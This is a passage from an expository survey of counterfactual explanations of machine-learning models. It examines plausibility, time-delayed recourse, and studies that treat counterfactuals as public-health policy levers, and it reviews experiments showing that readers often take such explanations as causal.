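A feasible change can also lead to a combination of features absent from the model's training data, where its prediction is very unreliable. Researchers call a counterfactual plausible if it resembles a real case. The survey of recourse lists three ways to test this: whether each value lies in a permitted range, whether the combination is common in the data, or whether it is close to an actual or typical case. The negative grade average that an early search suggested for a law student fails even the range test, which is the weakest of the three.

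A counterfactual can be plausible without being actionable. In a hypothetical example from the survey, the US refuses a visa to a PhD student from the Middle East who wants to attend a conference. A similar student born elsewhere would have got one. This counterfactual is plausible because many such students exist, but the applicant can't act on it because they can't change their birthplace.

Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*, apply a plausibility test to whole countries. Their model predicts events such as civil wars and coups from a country's type of government, its infant mortality and the number of years since its last period of instability. For Côte d'Ivoire in 2000, then an autocracy, it gave a 10% risk of instability within two years. The team changed the type of government and kept the other features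 fixed:

| Type of government | Predicted risk | Inside the convex hull? |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracy (actual) | 10% | yes |
| Partial autocracy | 10% | no |
| Factional democracy | 31% | yes |
| Partial democracy | 5% | yes |
| Democracy | 2% | no |

The convex hull is the smallest region that contains all the data and has no dents or holes. Any point inside it is a weighted average of recorded cases, so the model interpolates inside the hull and extrapolates outside it. Baillie and colleagues are therefore less confident in the 2% for democracy than in the 5% for partial democracy. They conclude that "it would be advantageous to encourage a partial degree of democracy" in Côte d'Ivoire.

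The hull test doesn't support that conclusion. It checks whether the training data include countries on either side of the altered one, but not why those countries were stable. The extra clinics in the previous section's example were also well inside the data, yet confounding made their predicted benefit four times too large. Partial democracies may also be stable because of something the model leaves out. Baillie and colleagues say they aren't claiming a causal effect for infant mortality or years of stability, and type of government needs the same caution.

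The test is also a weak check on whether the data include similar cases. If half of all countries vaccinate about 20% of their people and the other half about 90%, a rate of 55% is inside the hull, even though no country has a rate near 55%.

"Partial democracy" is another result given without an action that would produce it. A country might become one through a negotiated election, a revolt or foreign pressure, which carry very different risks. It might first spend years as a factional democracy, in which polarised groups compete for power and the predicted risk is 31%.

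### Planning a route

How far a change goes matters for individuals too. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a model that favours people with two to four years in their job, but not those with five or more. Someone who overshoots that range may end up no better off. With other models, someone who gets only halfway to the goal may be worse off than before.

Valero-Leal, Larrañaga and Bielza (2025), in *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning*, therefore look for a whole route. Their method first estimates p(x), the density of the data at each combination of features. It then looks for the route to a favourable prediction with the smallest value of

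∫ −log p(x) ds

The method adds up −log p(x) along the route, so each step adds more to the total where similar cases are rare. With invented numbers, a direct route of length 2 through a region with density 0.01 gives a total of 2 × 4.6 = 9.2. A detour of length 5 through a region with density 0.5 gives a total of 5 × 0.69 = 3.5, so the method selects the detour.

The researchers applied this to Environmental Protection Agency data on environmental quality in US counties, aiming to support policies that a county could realistically adopt. Because the estimated density reflects how features vary together, the method can show that better results in one area, such as air quality, tend to come with worse results in another. A search that changes one feature at a time would miss these tradeoffs.

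On 15 test datasets, the method found more "actionable" counterfactuals than an earlier method. But the researchers define actionability by the route to the counterfactual, so this mainly shows that the new method is better at finding short routes through dense data. Every stage of such a route resembles counties that exist, which makes the predictions along it more trustworthy. This doesn't show that any county has changed in that way, or could. For example, there are counties at almost every distance from the coast, but no county can move inland.

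A route also does not specify who would act, so someone would still have to identify an agency with the power and money to do so. A county's average income could rise because residents found better jobs or because poorer residents had to leave, and the data would look much the same. Valero-Leal and colleagues report that variables related to the housing crisis were important in their results, and warn of severe harm to communities. Records of how individual counties changed over time would be better evidence of feasibility than a comparison between counties.

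### Advice that expires

Even a feasible action may take so long to take effect that the advice is out of date. Lenders routinely retrain their models, for instance after a recession. A model fitted to the first wave of an epidemic may no longer describe the disease by the time a new hospital opens.

*Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) shows that advice can fail even if the model never changes. In the paper's example, a lender refuses Alice a loan and advises her to get a degree, which takes several years. Suppose that her score is 44, the cut-off is 50 and a degree adds 6 points. If rising prices lower her score by 1 point a year and the degree takes three years, she graduates with 44 + 6 − 3 = 47 points, and the lender refuses her again.

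Asking for new advice on graduation day doesn't solve the problem, because the next action will take time as well. A safety margin doesn't solve it either. If Alice had aimed for 8 extra points instead of 6, she would have qualified after two years but not after three. De Toni and colleagues prove that for any fixed margin, some combination of trend and delay will make it too small. Advice based on averages for similar people does remain valid if the process is stationary, meaning that its averages and patterns of variation stay the same over time. Tailoring advice to one individual is harder, because the exact best action for that person can be worked out in advance only if nothing random happens in the meantime.

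For linear models with limits on the size of their weights and features, the paper also gives an upper bound on how much the output can change after a delay. The bound is the sum of two terms, one for how much the model's weights have changed and one for how much the person's features have. A bank that promises to honour its old advice protects Alice against changes in the model, but to protect her against changes in her finances as well, it would have to promise her the loan whatever happened to them.

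De Toni and colleagues propose forecasting the person's features for the date when the action would take effect, then searching for the easiest action that works across the range of forecasts. For Alice, that is an action that raises her score by 9 points. In simulations, existing methods, including those with a safety margin, failed more often as trends grew stronger, while the new method held up better. The researchers knew the true causal equations in the tests on artificial data, but a real lender or ministry would have to estimate the trend. If Alice's score actually falls by 2 points a year, a 9-point action leaves her at 47 again.

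## Counterfactual explanations as a source of public-health policy levers

A policy lever is something a public body can change to affect a population outcome, such as a tax, a vaccination programme or the number of nurses it employs. Some researchers look for levers by treating a whole country or county as the case to explain. *Relax* (Chen, Silvestri and colleagues, 2021) does this for Covid-19 deaths and concludes that its method could suggest "actions that a country should take".

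The paper's search method, ReLAX, changes one feature at a time. It learns by trial and error which feature to change and by how much, and gets more reward for flipping the prediction with few, small changes. The main tests compare it with other methods on how often they flip the prediction, how many features they change and by how much, and how long they take. The Covid case study is meant to show that the results are useful in practice.

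Chen and colleagues gathered 17 features of 156 countries and labelled each country's risk of death from Covid as high or normal. They trained several models on 70% of the countries. The best one, which combines 500 decision trees, correctly classified about 40 of the remaining 47 countries (85%). Sixteen of those 47 were high-risk, so labelling every country normal would have been correct about 66% of the time.

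For the 16 high-risk countries, the search changed 1.67 features on average. Five changes stood out, and the paper gives an argument for each:

| Suggested change | The paper's argument |
|---|---|
| Lower death rate | It can cover a broader suggestion to improve a country's quality of life |
| Lower unemployment | More people may become aware of the risks and adopt a safe lifestyle |
| More nurses per 10,000 people | The US approved visas for more than 5,000 foreign nurses |
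| Smaller share of people in cities | The same as for unemployment |
| Lower obesity prevalence | Obesity goes with a 3.07 times higher risk of hospital admission in Covid patients aged 18 or under |

### Testing the five suggestions

Telling a government to lower its death rate does not tell it how to prevent deaths, which is what it wanted to know. The death rate also overlaps with the outcome if the figures date from the pandemic, because they then include Covid deaths. Older figures would largely reflect age. Japan, for example, has a higher death rate than many poorer countries because so many of its people are old. Chen and colleagues admit in a footnote that the suggestion "may sound odd" before offering the argument about quality of life. But the search changed the death rate, not quality of life, and a country where people live longer has more old people, who are the most likely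 to die of Covid.

Lower unemployment could mean more deaths or fewer, depending on how a government achieves it. If it reopens restaurants during an outbreak, more people work and more people catch the virus. If it pays firms to keep their staff on at home, unemployment also falls, but infections needn't rise. The model makes the same prediction in both cases if its other inputs stay the same. Unemployment also tends to accompany poverty and poor health, which could explain some or all of its relation to deaths. The paper has no data to support its argument about awareness and lifestyle.

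The share of people living in cities is a more plausible cause, since a virus spreads faster where people live close together. But more urban countries also differ in wealth, age, hospitals and how completely they record deaths. To lower the share, a government would have to get many people to move to the countryside, often further from a hospital. That would take decades, and people who moved quickly during an epidemic would carry the infection with them.

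Obesity does make Covid more dangerous for an individual. The figure in the table is weak evidence for this because it concerns hospital admissions among young patients, who account for very few Covid deaths. Even if we apply it to deaths at every age, lowering a country's obesity prevalence from 30% to 25% would reduce its average risk by only about 6%. Relative to the risk of people without obesity, the average would fall from 0.7 + 0.3 × 3.07 = 1.62 to 0.75 + 0.25 × 3.07 = 1.52. Only a country already close to the threshold would move from high to normal risk. The real effect would also depend on how the country reduced obesity, as the previous section explained.

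Nurse density is the most promising of the five because a ministry can pay for nurses, and nurses keep patients alive. The size of the effect is unknown. Richer countries have more nurses and better hospitals, which would exaggerate the benefit, but they also have older populations and record more of their deaths, which would hide it. Training takes years, so a country that needs nurses this winter has to recruit them from abroad. The 5,000 visas in the paper's example would add only 0.15 nurses per 10,000 people in a country of about 330 million.

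### Why sensible suggestions are weak evidence

Chen and colleagues call the suggestions sensible and even obvious, and say that their accuracy is "confirmed by the fact that many countries have indeed adopted similar strategies". But adoption doesn't show that the strategies work. Confirming the suggestions would require showing that countries which adopted these strategies had fewer deaths than they would otherwise have had, which Chen and colleagues don't attempt.

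The sensible directions are also less impressive than they look. Chen and colleagues allowed the search to change each feature only in a "plausible" direction, because it would make no sense to advise a country to increase unemployment. All five suggestions were therefore certain to point in a sensible direction, whatever the model had learned. If the search had been free to move each feature either way, five sensible directions would have been some evidence that the model had picked up real patterns, since random choices would all look sensible only one time in 32.

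The restriction can also hide errors. Suppose the model had learned that countries with more nurses have more Covid deaths, perhaps because they record more of their deaths. An unrestricted search might then have suggested dismissing nurses, which would have made the problem obvious. The restricted search would have changed another feature instead. Researchers who want to know whether a model's patterns make sense should therefore run the search without the restriction first. Shmueli and colleagues suggest a similarly modest use for counterfactual explanations, as prompts for research into the social and institutional mechanisms that produced the data.

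### Targets for preventing diabetes

Doctors, who advise individuals rather than countries, can at least try a suggestion and see what happens. In *A novel method to derive personalized minimum viable recommendations*, Lenatti, Carlevaro and colleagues (2022) aimed to give each patient the smallest set of changes that would take them out of the high-risk group for type 2 diabetes. They used Canadian medical records of 2,791 patients who later developed diabetes and 2,791 who did not. For the first group, they averaged measurements taken between six years and one year before diagnosis.

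The method draws one boundary around typical high-risk patients and another around typical low-risk patients. For each high-risk patient, it picks the nearest of 10,000 candidate points in the low-risk region. It can change seven features: blood sugar, blood pressure, body mass index (BMI), triglycerides (a type of blood fat) and three measures of cholesterol. Age and sex stay fixed, and a patient with hypertension can't lose the diagnosis.

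The nearest low-risk point lies on the edge of the low-risk region, where a small fluctuation could put the patient back at high risk. Lenatti and colleagues therefore shrank the region, aiming to leave fewer than 8% of the patients who later developed diabetes inside it. This produced larger changes for most groups. About 17% of the patients inside the smaller region still developed diabetes, compared with half of all patients in the data.

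The search found a target for 882 of 1,361 high-risk patients. The median changes were:

| Group | Fasting blood sugar (mmol/L) | Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | BMI (kg/m²) | HDL cholesterol (mmol/L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women with hypertension | −1.25 | −4.9 | −5.3 | +0.41 |
| Women without hypertension | −0.50 | −1.2 | +0.05 | +0.22 |
| Men with hypertension | −1.31 | −7.5 | −2.2 | +0.68 |
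| Men without hypertension | −0.80 | −2.4 | −2.0 | +0.76 |

Most of these medians look like ordinary medical advice, but many individual targets do not. For a quarter of the women without hypertension, the target BMI was at least 3.08 higher than their current one. For a woman 1.65 metres tall, that means gaining more than 8 kg. The search returned such targets because they were the nearest low-risk points and the method allowed BMI to rise.

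Lowering blood sugar is the most consistent suggestion but also the least informative, because diabetes is a disease of high blood sugar. A patient still needs to know whether to reach that target by changing their diet, exercising or taking a drug, and Lenatti and colleagues leave that choice to the doctor.

They also asked seven clinicians to judge some of the targets. All seven agreed with the targets for a 63-year-old woman, which lowered her blood sugar from 6.2 to 4.5 and her BMI from 28.7 to 25. Those targets also lowered her HDL, the "good" cholesterol, from 1.1 to 0.8, even though the paper gives the optimal level for women as above 1.3. Three of the seven disagreed with the targets for a severely obese man, which lowered his BMI from 44.1 to 40. The clinicians were sceptical that such a small reduction in BMI would lower his risk. Because the search looks for the smallest change,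 it may set targets that are too modest for some patients.

The clinicians' approval is limited evidence. When they saw the record of an 84-year-old woman who later developed diabetes, four of the seven rated her risk as minor.

No patient received the advice, so the study did not measure its effect on health. Lenatti and colleagues leave causal relationships among the features to future research. They imagine a doctor using the targets to plan treatment, then monitoring the patient until the model classifies them as low-risk. The new classification would show only that the prediction had changed. To learn whether the advice prevents diabetes, researchers would have to follow patients who received it and compare them with similar patients who did not.

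In the Diabetes Prevention Program, a large American trial reported in 2002, a programme of diet and exercise reduced new cases of diabetes by 58%, and the drug metformin reduced them by 31%. This is good evidence for those two actions, but it doesn't show that patients benefit from targets computed by a model.

### Later health studies

*Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* (2025) observes that researchers increasingly present counterfactual explanations for health "not just as explanations, but as recommendations".

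Some newer systems suggest changes to behaviour rather than to blood test results, which makes their suggestions easier to act on. *GlyTwin* (2025) does this for people with type 1 diabetes. *LLM-Powered Prediction of Hyperglycemia and Discovery of Behavioral Treatment Pathways* (2025) predicts whether a person's blood sugar will be too high after a meal. In one case, the prediction would change if the person ate more fibre, ate much more fibre even with extra cholesterol, or ate the same food and walked much more. A person can do any of these, but whether doing so would prevent the rise in blood sugar depends on the causal conditions discussed earlier.

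Other suggestions contain no action. *Towards Transparent and Accurate Diabetes Prediction Using Machine Learning* (2025) lists better "general health" among its actionable recommendations for avoiding diabetes. In *Use of What-if Scenarios to Help Explain Artificial Intelligence Models*, Mamun, Devoe and colleagues (2026) predict complications in childbirth using data from 1,457 labours, 112 of them abnormal. In their example, the model would have predicted a normal labour if the baby's heart rate had not shown an abnormal pattern. Like the cough in the Covid screening example, the pattern is a sign of the problem and not its cause.

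The most recent of these studies, *Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (2026), compares 245 coaching plans that use counterfactual projections with 245 generic plans. The counterfactual plans did significantly better on seven of ten measures of coaching quality. On one measure, raters gave the top rating to only the counterfactual plan in 170 pairs and to only the generic plan in 4. But the two kinds of plan were about equally likely to count as highly tailored (54% and 52%), and their statements about physiology were almost equally accurate (97.1% and 97.6%). These results are about the quality of the plans and don't show whether the plans made anyone healthier.

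A 2025 systematic review cited by Alalawi identifies clinical validation of counterfactual explanations as an open problem. The coaching study suggests that they can help people write better advice. This effect would be worth testing in a trial.

### Policy lessons from county data

Researchers also draw policy lessons from methods that rank a model's features by importance. The review *Machine learning and public health policy evaluation* suggests using LIME to find which factors, such as vaccination rates or access to hospitals, most influence whether a model classifies a health programme as effective. LIME explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model around it. As with SHAP, a factor that influences the classification is not necessarily a cause of the programme's effectiveness.

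*An interpretable machine learning model of cross-sectional U.S. county-level obesity prevalence* (Allen and Rehman, 2023), for example, presents a model that uses 64 features to predict obesity prevalence in 3,142 US counties and explains 79% of the variation. The most important feature is physical inactivity, followed by diabetes and smoking. In a simplified version of the model, the counties with the highest predicted obesity are those where at least 34% of adults are inactive and at least 16% have diabetes.

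A search for counterfactual explanations could easily suggest reducing diabetes to reduce obesity, although the paper states that obesity is a risk factor for diabetes, not the reverse. If a county prevented diabetes with a drug that had no effect on weight, the model would predict less obesity even though residents weighed the same. The direction of causation is less clear for inactivity, which can both cause obesity and result from it. The paper acknowledges this but still suggests that efforts to increase physical activity may be essential to reducing obesity.

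An earlier study of county obesity left out inactivity, diabetes and smoking because of endogeneity, which includes cases where the outcome affects a predictor. Its model explained only 66% of the variation. Allen and Rehman treat the omission as a weakness because it made social and economic features look more important than in their own model. They are right to include the three features for prediction, but the earlier study had good reason to leave out at least diabetes for choosing policies. Diabetes is an effect of obesity, and including an effect can make the model more accurate while reducing the importance it assigns to the causes.

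Yang and Vanness (2026), in *Predicting changes in U.S. county health*, avoid part of this problem by using features measured before the outcome. They used conditions in 2,509 counties from 2010 to 2014 to predict how premature mortality changed between 2015 and 2019. They measured premature mortality as years of life lost before age 75 per 100,000 people. The most important features included the starting levels of obesity, physical inactivity and college education (the share of adults aged 25 to 44 with at least some education after high school).

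Because their machine learning model gives no simple overall effect, Yang and Vanness also ran a conventional regression that accounts for neighbouring counties. Of these three features, only college education was statistically significant. Each additional percentage point of college education was associated with 9.57 fewer years of life lost. Over the same period, years of life lost rose by 496 in the average county. Even if the whole association were causal, offsetting that rise would take an increase of about 52 percentage points in college education.

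Yang and Vanness state that their analysis "does not establish causality". They also warn that the counties with missing data are mostly in the Mountain West and northern plains, so the results may not apply there. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they refer to gains from "improvements in post-secondary education". The 9.57 figure comes from comparing counties that started with different levels of education, not from measuring what happened where education improved, and the top features were all starting levels rather than rates of change. Counties with many graduates in 2010 may also have had better jobs and hospitals, which could have kept improving health whatever happened to education.

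Valero-Leal and colleagues did use counterfactual explanations for counties. Their outcome is an environmental quality index that the Environmental Protection Agency calculates from the same kinds of variables that the counterfactual search changes. Less pollution therefore improves the index by definition, and confounding is not an issue. However, the paper interprets a better score as better lives, and whether that is true remains unknown.

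The search prioritised air quality for New York and favoured better public transport and roads for Conejos, a rural county in Colorado. For Los Angeles, it lowered the average concentrations of two pesticides, methoxychlor and dinoseb, and Valero-Leal and colleagues took this to suggest policies for local agriculture. But the US had banned dinoseb in 1986 and methoxychlor in 2003, so a county would have little left to regulate. The paper leaves causality to future work.

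### Survey answers as policy levers

A newer method looks for policy levers in questionnaire responses. *Discovering Sparse Counterfactual Factors via Latent Adjustment for Survey-based Community Intervention* (Ashraf, Sabir and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey of 1,021 people in Beijing about public transport and rewards for low-carbon travel. The survey isn't about health, but the method is meant for public programmes in general, and a health ministry could apply it to a survey about vaccination.

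The method compresses the answers into a few underlying factors and sorts respondents into three groups. It then searches for changes to the answers of the group least favourable to green travel (355 people) that would make that group resemble the most favourable one. A penalty keeps the number of changed answers small. The search selected eight "policy levers", but three account for about 95% of the listed changes. All three are rewards people could get for their carbon credits: discounts on health insurance, fitness vouchers and health check-ups.

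Ashraf and colleagues report that the changes converted 61 of the 355 people, meaning that each person's score in a simple predictive model rose from below 0.5 to at least 0.5. The changes were made only to the model's inputs, and nobody's actual travel or rewards changed. The average score rose only from 0.434 to 0.470, so many of the 61 were probably close to the cut-off already. Even if we treat the scores as true probabilities and the changes as causal, the expected gain is 355 × 0.0365, or about 13 extra people in favour of green travel.

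The number of conversions also depends heavily on the settings. Over four runs with different random starting points, the average was 40. Using five groups of respondents instead of three lowered the count from 61 to 5. Doubling the penalty on changed answers lowered it to 6, and tripling the penalty lowered it to zero. Ashraf and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best results, so 61 is optimistic even as a description of the model.

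A more basic problem is that the features record how people answered questions about rewards, and the search changes those answers. A city can offer a discount on health insurance, but it can't decide how much people want one. If people in the target group gave the discount low ratings because they don't care about it, offering it to them may achieve nothing. The model's predictions about the reward are based on people who already like it, not on the people the policy would target. Ashraf and colleagues say that the weights guiding their search are not estimates of causal effects, and neither are the conversions.

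### From areas to individuals, and back

A relation between areas need not hold for the people in them. Smoking in the county obesity model is a good example. Counties with more smokers have more obesity, but smokers tend to weigh less than non-smokers, and people often gain weight when they quit. Some invented numbers show how both can be true:

| | Share who smoke | Obesity among smokers | Obesity among non-smokers | Obesity overall |
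|---|---|---|---|---|
| County A | 10% | 20% | 25% | 24.5% |
| County B | 30% | 35% | 40% | 38.5% |

In each county, smokers are 5 percentage points less likely to be obese than non-smokers. But county B has more smokers and more obesity, because something else, such as poverty, increases both. A model fitted to the county totals would predict that obesity in county B would fall to 24.5% if only 10% of its people smoked. If smoking lowers the chance of obesity by 5 points, the actual result would be 0.1 × 35 + 0.9 × 40 = 39.5%, slightly more than before, though reducing smoking would still save lives.

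Inferring from individuals to areas can go wrong too. Suppose that 20% of people catch a disease in a district where nobody is vaccinated. In another district, 60% of people are vaccinated, and 2% of vaccinated people and 8% of unvaccinated people catch it. Comparing people within the second district suggests that vaccination lowers a person's risk by only 6 points, because the unvaccinated also benefit from having fewer infected people around them. If the districts are otherwise alike, the vaccination programme lowered infections from 20% to 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 8% = 4.4%, or by 15.6 points. A ministry would therefore estimate the programme's effect better by comparing the two districts than by comparing individuals within one.

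### When areas affect one another

A counterfactual search run on one country at a time holds all other countries fixed, which is unrealistic for several of the levers above. If all 16 high-risk countries tried to increase their nurse density by recruiting abroad, they would compete for the same nurses. When the US admits 5,000 foreign nurses, other countries lose them. The model might predict fewer deaths in the country that gains the nurses, but the world has no more nurses than before, and the country that loses them may need them more.

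College education has the same problem, since a county can raise its share of graduates by attracting them from next door. Suppose the share rises from 50% to 60% this way. In Yang and Vanness, a 10-point difference is associated with about 96 fewer years of life lost per 100,000 people. But the neighbouring county has lost those graduates, and both counties' mortality figures can change without anyone becoming healthier. Accounting for neighbouring counties in a regression helps with the statistics, but we still can't tell from it whether a county gained graduates by educating its residents or by replacing them.

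Infections also cross borders, so the effect of a district's policy depends on what its neighbours do. Models that simulate how a disease spreads can represent this. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) argues that forecasting "does not answer counterfactual questions" about other actions, and uses such a simulation instead. With earlier access to vaccines and stricter mask rules, hospital admissions in the simulated epidemic peak later and at a lower level. A simulation can trace the consequences of a policy, but their size depends on what its designers assumed about masks and vaccines.

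### When a policy is large

A national policy may change surrounding conditions that a small change would leave mostly as they were. A person who gets a degree may find a better-paid job and be able to afford a healthier life, but if everyone gets one, the number of well-paid jobs may not grow as fast, and the advantage would shrink. A county model can't capture this effect, because only some counties in its data had many graduates. Similarly, a few hundred new passengers make no difference to Beijing's buses, but a few million could make them so crowded that people go back to their cars.

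Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relations estimated under one policy may change under another, which economists call the Lucas critique. It applies to health because people and institutions respond to policy changes. If a government doubles its number of nurses, it may have to hire less experienced ones, or it may not have enough hospital beds for them to staff. The benefit of an extra nurse in past data would then be a poor guide to the benefit of the last nurse hired.

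### Starting from a policy

Some of these problems become easier if researchers start with a policy instead of searching for a feature to change. *Predictive estimation of economic outcome changes associated with legal frameworks* (Lu, Liu and Pang, 2026) uses measures such as school closures, mask rules and limits on gatherings as inputs, so a government knows what each input means. The paper calls its system the Counterfactual Policy Optimizer, but it explains that "counterfactual" refers to comparing scenarios in a model, and it makes no causal claim. Governments tend to close schools when infections are rising, and infections also harm the economy, so closures could easily appear to cause both in a predictive model. Because the system predicts an economic outcome, the option with the best prediction could be one in which more people die.

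Policy evaluations go further and estimate what would have happened without a policy that a government adopted. In 1988, California passed Proposition 99, which increased the tax on cigarettes by 25 cents. *SCouT* (2022) estimates its effect by building a "synthetic California" from 38 states that had introduced no major tobacco policy. By about 2000, sales per person in the real California were 45 packs lower than in the synthetic one. An earlier and better-known study by Alberto Abadie and co-authors put the difference at about 26 packs a year. The estimates differ widely, but both describe the effect of a known action on a real outcome, and both indicate that the law reduced sales.

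*Covariate-Adjusted Deep Causal Learning for Heterogeneous Panel Data Models* (2025) studies compulsory vaccination using 2021 data from 64 states and territories in the US and Canada. It estimates that without the mandates there would have been more Covid cases and especially more deaths. This is more useful to a health ministry than knowing how a model's prediction changes with a higher vaccination rate, because it estimates the effect of the mandate itself. The estimate is reliable only if the method properly accounted for other differences between places with and without mandates.

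An evaluation can also leave unclear which action to take. *Two Burning Questions on COVID-19* (2020) estimates how many people would have died in each country under different levels of movement, and checks its method against countries that had each level. It finds that deaths fall substantially even when movement drops by only 10% to 40%. But movement, like obesity, can fall in several ways, and in some countries many people stayed at home before anyone told them to. So a ministry can learn from the estimate that less movement would help, but not which order to issue to reduce it.

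## How people read counterfactual explanations

Several researchers in the previous section treated a change to a model's input as policy advice, even though they had built the models. Lay readers know less about models, and they are used to hearing counterfactuals as statements about causes. Rachel McCloy and Ruth Byrne, for example, studied how people judge the case of a runner who loses a race after taking a painkiller that causes fatigue. People tend to blame the painkiller if the runner could have taken one without that side effect, but blame it less if the other painkiller would also have caused fatigue.

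In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether people make the same kind of causal judgement when the counterfactual is only about a model. Their two experiments had 364 participants in total.

### Should Tom buy an office plant?

In the first experiment, 93 people imagined that their friend Tom had asked them how to increase his salary. They considered nine factors. Two of these, having an advanced degree and working in the public or private sector, could plausibly affect pay. An office plant and a smart watch have no obvious connection to it. Expensive clothes, expensive haircuts and a rented penthouse are more likely to result from a high salary than to cause one. The other two factors were hours of sleep and frequent skiing trips.

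One group of 30 heard nothing about AI. A second group of 31 learned that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000 (close to the UK median). A third group of 32 also got a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

For each factor, everyone rated from 0 to 100 whether they would expect people with it to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom act on it in the hope of a higher salary. Both questions are needed because someone who thinks that mainly well-paid people rent penthouses should give renting one a high rating on the first question and a low rating on the second. If explanations raised both ratings, people might only have decided that the factors were better predictors than they had thought. If explanations raised only the second,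 people must have changed their minds about what Tom could achieve by acting, which Tešić and Hahn count as a change in causal belief.

The explanations clearly raised only the second answer. The same happened in the second experiment among people who saw no warning. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups didn't really differ.

| Comparison | Does the factor predict salary? | Should Tom act on it? |
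|---|---|---|
| First experiment: prediction vs no AI | different (p = 0.03) | no clear difference (p = 0.74) |
| First experiment: explanation vs prediction only | no clear difference (p = 0.36) | higher with explanation (p < 0.001) |
| Second experiment: prediction vs no AI | different (p = 0.001) | higher with prediction (p < 0.001) |
| Second experiment: explanation vs prediction only | no clear difference (p = 0.31) | higher with explanation (p = 0.02) |

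In the first experiment, the explanations had no significant effect on advice about the degree or the sector, which people were willing to recommend anyway. The effect came from the other seven factors. People who saw an explanation dismissed an office plant less firmly, but few strongly recommended one. Tešić and Hahn describe the overall effect as relatively small (η² = 0.03, meaning that people's group accounted for about 3% of the variation in their answers).

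With about 30 people per group, the first experiment could have missed a small change in how predictive people thought the factors were. The explanations were also invented, and no realistic salary model would change its prediction because of an office plant alone. People who read such an explanation might reasonably have concluded that the plant was a sign of something important. But then they should also have rated the plant as a better predictor, and neither experiment clearly showed that they did.

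### What a warning changes

The second experiment used the same materials with 271 new participants, about half of whom also saw a notice. The version for people who got explanations said that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with a higher salary doesn't necessarily cause one, and that the explanations were also about those correlations. The notice appeared on its own page and again before the questions.

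The notice made people who got explanations less willing to recommend the factors (p = 0.01). Their answers fell to about the same level as those of people who had seen only the prediction, so the notice removed the extra effect of the explanations but not the effect of having heard about the AI system. Tešić and Hahn report in an appendix that people who had read both the explanations and the notice were still more willing to recommend the factors than people who had never heard of the system (p < 0.001). The notice made no significant difference to people who had seen only the prediction (p = 0.39).

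These results may not apply to real decisions. Tom was fictional, so bad advice harmed no one. Participants answered within minutes of reading the notice, and a warning on the first page of a long report might have less effect. The participants were all native English speakers in the UK or Ireland, recruited online, and about three-quarters were women.

Most people also already have opinions about salary. Tešić and Hahn expect explanations to have at least as much effect on less familiar subjects, where people have fewer beliefs to weigh against them. If so, an official reading about nurse density and Covid deaths might be easier to mislead than someone reading about office plants, but the experiments didn't test this. Tešić and Hahn also suggest that explanations with several changes at once may be less persuasive than the single-change explanations they used.

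Neither experiment included another type of explanation, so they can't show whether counterfactuals mislead people more than, say, a ranking of features. *Features of Explainability* (2022) compared counterfactual and causal explanations, but it tested how well people understood a simple AI system, not what they believed about the world. Its 127 volunteers predicted the system's decisions more accurately with counterfactual explanations than with none, but no more accurately than with causal explanations. They were still more satisfied with the counterfactual explanations and trusted them more. An agency that chose a type of explanation by asking readers which they preferred could therefore end up with counterfactuals even if readers understood them no better.

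### Why more information may not help

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. All nine understood that the changes in a counterfactual explanation have to happen together. But seven also assumed that the features in the smallest change were the ones that had mattered most to the original score. These can be different features. A history of late payments might account for most of a low score, even if the smallest change that reaches the target is a slightly lower balance.

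The participants then saw two other types of explanation alongside the counterfactual, and later used a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation. Neither reliably corrected their mistakes. Some thought the new explanations confirmed what they already believed, and others ignored the ones that didn't fit.

Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first tells people why the explanation in front of them can't answer their question, then gives them one that can. They tested it online with 316 people, using feature importance scores and response curves instead of counterfactuals. Each person answered ten questions without the chatbot's help. For six of them, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The results for feature importance scores were as follows, with the last column calculated from the other two:

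| What people had seen beforehand | All questions correct | Answerable questions correct | Unanswerable questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation with a brief description | 49% | 68% | 37% |
| Plus a chatbot that explained its limits | 62% | 79% | 50% |
| Plus a chatbot that also gave a suitable explanation | 76% | 80% | 73% |

People also did better on the answerable questions, so they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" more often. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since the chatbot groups had to ask at least ten questions and spent about six minutes longer on the study. But the two chatbot groups took about the same time, so practice is unlikely to explain the difference between 50% and 73%. Telling people what an explanation can't show seems to work better when they also learn where to find the answer.

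A health ministry would need evidence about causes to answer that, but the questions in this study were all about the model. In the interviews, Xuan and colleagues even counted the counterfactual explanation as a valid basis for saying what an applicant could change to score 50. As the earlier example of salary and savings showed, that is safe only if the changes don't affect other features.

### Professional readers

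No published experiment seems to have tested whether clinicians or policy staff read counterfactual explanations as causal. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a systematic review of models for patients with sepsis in intensive care, found 64 studies that reported using an explanation method. Few connected the explanations to treatment decisions or to what clinicians did.

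The closest evidence comes from *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2024), a field experiment with 156 counsellors at a public employment service. A model predicted which jobseekers would be out of work for a year or more, and the counsellors could accept or change its rating. Counsellors in three job centres saw only the rating and the risk score, while those in three others also saw the features that contributed most to each prediction, according to SHAP.

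The model associated a college education with a higher risk of long-term unemployment, whereas the counsellors seemed to believe the opposite. For people the model rated as high-risk, the counsellors' final ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less accurate when they saw explanations. Accuracy was a further 10 points lower when the listed features included a college education. Most of that further loss came from cases where the counsellors overruled the model.

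The counsellors may have taken the list to mean that going to college makes it harder to find work, and rejected the prediction because that sounded wrong. The association could instead arise because graduates who find jobs easily rarely register with the service. But the researchers inferred the counsellors' beliefs from how they changed the ratings and didn't ask them about causes. Only six centres took part, so other differences between them could also have affected the results.

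### Causal language in published studies

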